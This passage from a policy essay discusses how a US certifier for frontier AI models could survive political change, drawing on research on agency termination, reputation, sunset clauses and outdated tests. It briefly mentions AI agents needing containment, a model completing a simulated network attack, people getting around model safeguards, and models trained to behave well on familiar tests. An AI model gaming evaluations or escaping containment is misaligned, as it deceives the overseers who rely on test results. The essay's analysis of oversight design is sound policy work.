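The NTSB can demand evidence, but it cannot ground an aircraft or fine anyone. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and the Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to any recommendations addressed to it. Courts may not use the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. Manufacturers also help with the technical work, so the board depends somewhat on the industry, as a certifier does. The board is not immune from politics either. Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, one of its Democratic members, in May 2025.

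The federal government has no such body for AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, including notifying the government and confirming that an AI agent is contained before it resumes work. CAISI wrote them with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. If the NSA also reviewed models before release, it could receive reports about failures it had missed. A small investigation board that could obtain a developer's logs would cost little, and because it would only investigate and report, it might keep more legal protection from the president than a certifier could.

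### What to publish and what to keep secret

AI safety tests can't be as open as car safety tests. The government crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public, as the Associated Press notes, and that data doesn't help anyone do harm. But a full record of Heron breaking into a network could show others how to do it.

The AI Security Institute's reports are a possible model for how much to publish. They give the number of attempts and successes, the token budget and the test's weaknesses, but not a usable attack. The institute has also begun releasing parts of its evaluation software so that others can examine its methods. American officials already know how to withhold test material, since the federal standards institute that houses CAISSI launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers have not seen.

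Some secret material can be checked without being made public. Before testing Heron, the certifier could publish a short code, called a hash, computed from its confidential test plan. If anyone later changed the number of runs in the plan, the file would produce a different hash. Cleared members of Congress from both parties could read the full report and confirm that the public summary matched it. Findings that describe a software flaw could become public on a set date, after the owners have had time to repair it.

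The rules themselves should still be public. The June order lets agencies share their secret assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials can choose who learns what. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the August framework published, and that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could no longer run its own tests on an American model before release, and doubtful voters would lose one of the few checks on the US government's verdict that neither American party controls.

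## Making the arrangement outlast its sponsors

A certifier that Congress created in 2027 would have to work with a new president in January 2029, and probably with several new majorities in Congress within a decade. Political scientists have measured how American agencies and laws fare after such changes. Agencies with some kinds of legal protection have lasted longer, but most of the research tracks whether an organisation still existed, not whether it still did its job.

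### How long federal agencies last

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997, contrary to the common belief that government agencies never die. That is 59%, though his abstract gives 62%. He estimated that, in any one year, agencies created by statute faced about half the termination risk of those created by executive action. The risk was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began, and about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency. It was 236% higher after full control passed from one party to the other.

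Lewis's measure of party is crude. If a Democratic Congress created Heron's certifier while Trump was president, the measure would count a Democratic president in 2029 as unfriendly to the certifier.

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used nearly the same data to ask whether agencies insulated from the president last longer. They did, by these estimates:

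| Feature | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|
| Exempt from the White House's normal budget review | Close to 60%, against 20% without it |
| Fixed terms for leaders | About 35%, against 25% |
| Limit on members from one party | More than twice as high |
| Created by statute | 20 to 30 points higher |

Fixed terms and party limits don't make an agency legally harder to abolish, so Lewis looked for another reason they might help it survive. He argues that a president can pull an ordinary agency towards his own views and annoy Congress. An agency insulated by these rules stays closer to the middle of Congress, so Congress has less reason to close it. Lewis assumed this link because there is no common way to measure the policies of hundreds of different agencies.

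Since the *Slaughter* ruling, a president can get around both features at most agencies by firing members, so these features would probably protect a new certifier less than they protected the agencies Lewis studied. He also found that commissions were less durable than agencies with a single head unless they had these protections. A five-member AI commission might therefore be a poor choice if the president could dismiss its members. Creating the certifier by statute and protecting its budget look more useful. But Lewis left out advisory bodies and research institutions, so his results are a weaker guide to an institute that only tests models and reports on them.

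### What a lower risk is worth

Lewis's second article covers 250 terminations in 6,376 agency-years (one agency observed for one year), an average risk of about 3.9% a year. Assuming the yearly risk r is constant, an agency's chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% (two-thirds above average) | 51% | 26% |
| 3.9% (average) | 67% | 45% |
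| 2% (about half the average) | 82% | 67% |

Halving the average risk would therefore raise a certifier's chance of lasting ten years by about 15 percentage points. But a designer can't assume that copying the features of long-lived agencies would halve the risk. Congress may give its strongest protections to agencies that many members already want to keep, and those agencies might have lasted anyway.

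An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that popular agencies have a 1% chance of being abolished each year and unpopular ones 6%, and that insulation makes no difference to either. If 70% of insulated agencies are popular but only 30% of the others are, 79% of the insulated agencies will survive ten years, compared with 65% of the others. That gap of about 15 points would come entirely from popularity. Lewis controlled for divided government at an agency's creation and for the kind of work it did, but had no direct measure of how much support an agency had.

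### Risk by age and after elections

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) used a version of the same data, with 398 agencies and 227 terminations, to find out when agencies are most at risk of termination. The risk was low at first, rose, and then generally fell. The abstract puts the peak at five years and the conclusion at 12. In the model that assumed least about the shape of the curve, they placed the peak at year two or five. For a certifier created in 2027, years two and five would be 2029 and 2032, both in the next president's first term.

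Carpenter and Lewis attribute the pattern to how politicians learn. An agency's failures are rare, and closing it is expensive, so politicians wait for evidence before they act. A competent agency that has bad luck can then look incompetent. If a good certifier suffered one public failure every ten years on average (an assumed figure), the chance of at least one in its first five years would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. Before its first approval, a certifier should therefore tell Congress how many mistakes to expect from even a sound process.

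Research also finds that government programmes are vulnerable in their early years. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that during its first decade a programme has a 4% to 5% chance each year of being ended or substantially changed. He was citing research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who followed all 2,059 federal domestic programmes enacted between 1971 and 2003. According to Good Authority's *The Policy Consequences of the 2010 Election*, they found that a programme's chance of being ended doubled when the party that had enacted it lost 10% of its seats in Congress, and fell by 80% when that party gained 10%. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* mentions a spike in programme terminations in President Reagan's first year.

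Democrats will start 2027 with at least 315 seats across the two chambers, so a 10% loss would be about 32 seats, and parties have lost more than that in a single midterm. If voters and politicians saw the certifier as a Democratic achievement, its risk could double after one ordinary defeat.

Formal protections did not save the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. It had a statute, an exemption from White House budget review and a governing board split equally between the parties. Republicans still closed it in 1995, soon after they took control of Congress. They said they were saving money, but Carpenter and Lewis report that many also resented its expansion into subjects such as health care. A certifier that kept to catastrophic risks would give its opponents less reason for such resentment.

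### Whether Congress rewrites the law

Congress can also change the law an agency applies while leaving the agency in place. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) examined what leads Congress to amend significant laws, whether to strengthen or weaken them. They found that laws written by politically diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate when a law was enacted affected its durability, as did later political conditions and court rulings.

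This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that bipartisan sponsorship will make a law permanent. *The roots of legislative durability* is more encouraging. It traces 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012, and finds that the most durable were deliberated at length, usually went to several committees, and passed before the final rush of a congressional session. Their bills also tended to exclude unrelated subjects.

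The findings are compatible, because a coalition can be diverse without having worked through its disagreements. In 2027 a Democratic Congress will need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, so any certification law will come from a diverse coalition. Its sponsors should expect amendments, but they can still hold proper hearings instead of adding the certifier to a huge defence bill in December, when few members would have time to read it.

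### Surviving in name only

Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has really ended if its former staff do the same work under a new legal body. The Interstate Commerce Commission closed in 1995, but the new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining functions. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who studied British agencies, also distinguish the end of an agency from the end of its policy. Lewis counted an agency as ended even if its work continued elsewhere, but not if only its name changed. By his rules, the AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI, would count as surviving.

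The opposite case, in which the office remains but stops doing its work, matters more for Heron. Troy, Whitman and Wiser (2025), in *Federal Agencies and the Future of Presidential Power*, argue that political shifts tend to change the subject and scope of agencies' missions. According to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE’s Final Failure*, Congress rejected 44 of the 46 eliminations that Trump proposed in the 2026 budget. The proposed eliminations included the board that investigates chemical accidents. This is good evidence that Congress protects existing bodies from formal closure, but funding alone can't keep an agency doing its work, because its leaders can accept the budget and still cancel its tests.

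A designer can include both dangers in the calculation. Assume that a certifier has a 2% yearly risk of closure and, separately, a 5% yearly risk of losing its function for good. Its chance of still doing its job after ten years is

(0.98 × 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 0.49.

Halving the risk of closure would raise this to 54%, while halving the risk of lost function would raise it to 63%. With these assumed numbers, a duty to publish every result, which outsiders could enforce in court, might be worth more than another legal obstacle to abolition.

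### Groups that would miss the certificate

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares reforms that lasted with ones that did not. Both parties supported the 1986 tax reform, which removed many special tax breaks, but Congress soon began adding new ones. Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, lasted much better. Airlines had reorganised their routes around it and new companies had entered the market, so going back would have been costly for them. Wide support at the start helped both reforms pass, but only deregulation created businesses that depended on it.

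Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) give Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, as an example of a law that built its own support. People who receive it feel entitled to it, and politicians who threaten it risk losing their votes. A certificate for Heron would have no such beneficiaries, because the people it protected, such as patients at a hospital where it prevented a cyberattack, would never know it had helped them.

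The most likely defenders of certification are developers that have already paid to comply, evaluators that earn fees from testing, and businesses that need to know which models are safe to connect to their systems. This group is small in 2026. Anthropic supported California's SB 813, and the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors, who will want to keep the work. But evaluators may defend an easy test as readily as a good one, and large developers may support a rule because it burdens smaller rivals.

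Hospitals, banks and water companies would be better allies, because they would suffer from a dangerous model and have no stake in getting one certified. They are also in every congressional district. The certifier could give them a short notice for each model, listing the tests it had run and the safeguards they must leave switched on. If they wrote those notices into their own security rules, a member of Congress who wanted to abolish the certifier would hear complaints from organizations in their own district.

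### A reputation for competence

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's authority came as much from its reputation as from its legal powers. Scientists, doctors, drug companies and politicians each had to believe the agency was competent. Starting in 1960, in the most famous example, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. Doctors in other countries then found that it caused severe birth defects. Kelsey became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress gave the FDA more power over new drugs.

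Her decision looked right because other countries had sold the drug. An AI certifier will seldom have such a comparison. If it held Heron back, the disaster it feared would not happen, and the developer could say the danger had never existed. The certifier could instead build a record by publishing predictions that outsiders can check, such as how soon someone will find a way around a model's safeguards.

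A good record may still not be enough to keep an agency open. Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, those that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, but ministers tended to close agencies that their predecessors had created.

As of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute has made a better start than CAISI, its American counterpart, because other researchers can judge its work from its published reports. CAISI no longer publishes reports on particular systems, so supporters of both parties have little evidence for trusting it.

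### Insurers, purchasers, courts and foreign regulators

A certificate becomes harder to abolish when other institutions rely on it in their own decisions. No American government body yet issues one for frontier models, but parts of the necessary system exist.

**Insurers.** In 1894 an electrical engineer, William Merrill, founded what became Underwriters Laboratories with money from fire insurers. The insurers wanted to know which electrical products were likely to start fires, and manufacturers wanted to be on the approved list. The laboratory still exists today. The nearest AI equivalent is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, which combines insurance for AI agents with certification against its own standard. But it deals with business risks such as leaked data, and a catastrophe caused by Heron could be too large for an ordinary insurer. Since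 January 2026, standard policy wording has also let American insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI, and those that do have no reason to care whether a model is certified.

**Government purchasers.** The Obama administration created FedRAMP, a common security review for cloud services, in 2011 without a new law. Companies spent heavily to qualify because they wanted federal customers. The programme survived two changes of party in the White House before Congress put it into statute in December 2022. The second Trump administration overhauled it but kept it. FedRAMP reviews a service's security, not whether a model could help make a weapon. Trump's 2025 order already sets conditions for federal purchases of language models, but they concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Congress could require agencies to buy only models with a catastrophic-risk certificate. If it left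 that rule to an executive order, the next president could revoke the order in a day, and the certificate would lose its largest customer.

**Courts.** Under SB 813, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence if someone sues a developer. If juries came to treat such audits as a sign of reasonable care, developers would want the system to continue. California has until January 2028 to write its criteria, so it will probably be years before we know how juries treat the audits.

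In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but neither government accepted the other's verdict in place of its own. If Europe's AI Office agreed to use American test results, American companies would lose time and money abroad if the certifier were abolished. That arrangement would be politically safer than making Heron's American certificate depend on a foreign decision.

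Reliance can also protect a certifier that deserves to lose business. American regulators had written credit ratings into the rules for banks and investment funds long before the rating agencies misjudged mortgage securities. So investors still needed ratings after the 2008 crisis, and in 2010 Congress had to order regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules.

### When a test lasts too long

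A durable arrangement is dangerous if it locks in a bad standard, and AI standards can become outdated quickly. The newer version of Mythos Preview already completed the British institute's simulated attack in most of its ten attempts. If models keep improving, most will soon do the same, and the test will no longer distinguish the strongest models from the rest.

Suppose that the longest task a model can finish doubles every six months. A standard built around the institute's 20-hour attack would then have to cover models capable of 320-hour tasks after two years and 20,480-hour tasks (about ten years of one person's work) after five. A test designed for 20-hour tasks might miss the dangers that such models pose.

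European car certification shows how test results can become less informative if nobody replaces an ageing test. From the 1990s until 2017, laboratories measured fuel use on a gentle driving cycle that manufacturers learned to exploit. Cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42% more by 2015, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. AI developers could likewise exploit familiar tests by training models to behave well on them.

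Outdated rules also cause political fights. *Litigating Policy Drift* describes how a law's effect can change when conditions change but policymakers leave its wording alone, as when inflation reduces the value of a minimum wage set in dollars. The groups that gain can defend the old text in court while denying that they chose the result. The FRONTIER Act's fixed computing threshold could lead to such a dispute.

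### Sunset clauses, reviews and delegated updates

| Remedy | If nobody acts | Main risk of party conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The certifier or its powers expire | High: every member must vote on the whole arrangement again |
| Scheduled review | The old standard usually stays | Moderate: new officials can reverse their predecessors |
| Delegated updating | The old tests stay | Lower, unless a faction controls the certifier |

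A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. This forces legislators to reconsider a bad arrangement, but it also lets opponents end a good one by blocking the renewal vote. Suppose a certifier has a 2% yearly risk of closure and must win renewal in years five and ten, with an assumed 90% chance each time. Its chance of surviving all ten years, including both renewals, is 0.98¹⁰ × 0.9² ≈ 66%. The two votes would cancel the benefit of halving the average yearly risk from 4% to 2%, since a certifier with a 4% risk and no renewal votes would have about the same chance (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%).

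Certification may also continue after the law authorizing it expires. Congress let the Export Administration Act lapse in 2001, and presidents kept export controls going under emergency powers until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018. If a certifier's statute expired the same way, a president might continue the approvals alone, which delegation was meant to avoid.

Scheduled reviews allow a standard to be reconsidered while the institution that sets it stays in place. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality limits every five years with advice from scientists. In 2020, under Trump, the agency kept its annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. In 2024, under Biden, it lowered the limit to 9, and in November 2025, under Trump again, it asked a court to strike down the lower limit. The science had developed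 in the meantime, but the parties still reached different conclusions about it despite the regular timetable.

Delegated updating is the fastest remedy because the certifier can replace a test without asking Congress. But a captured certifier could weaken the test in the same way, and federal vaccine advice shows that new leaders can quickly change what an expert body recommends. The safest way to delegate is to let the certifier change how it measures a danger but not how much danger the law tolerates. Legislators could review the tolerated level through the single vote, proposed earlier, on a table of limits. If they rejected the new limits, the old ones would stay in force.

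Expiry dates are better suited to the tests than to the certifier. Each test could lapse after a year unless the evaluators showed that it still distinguished dangerous models from safer ones. Before replacing a test, they could run the old and new versions on the same five older models and publish both sets of results. If a model that had failed the old test passed the new one, the certifier would have to explain why before using the new test on Heron.
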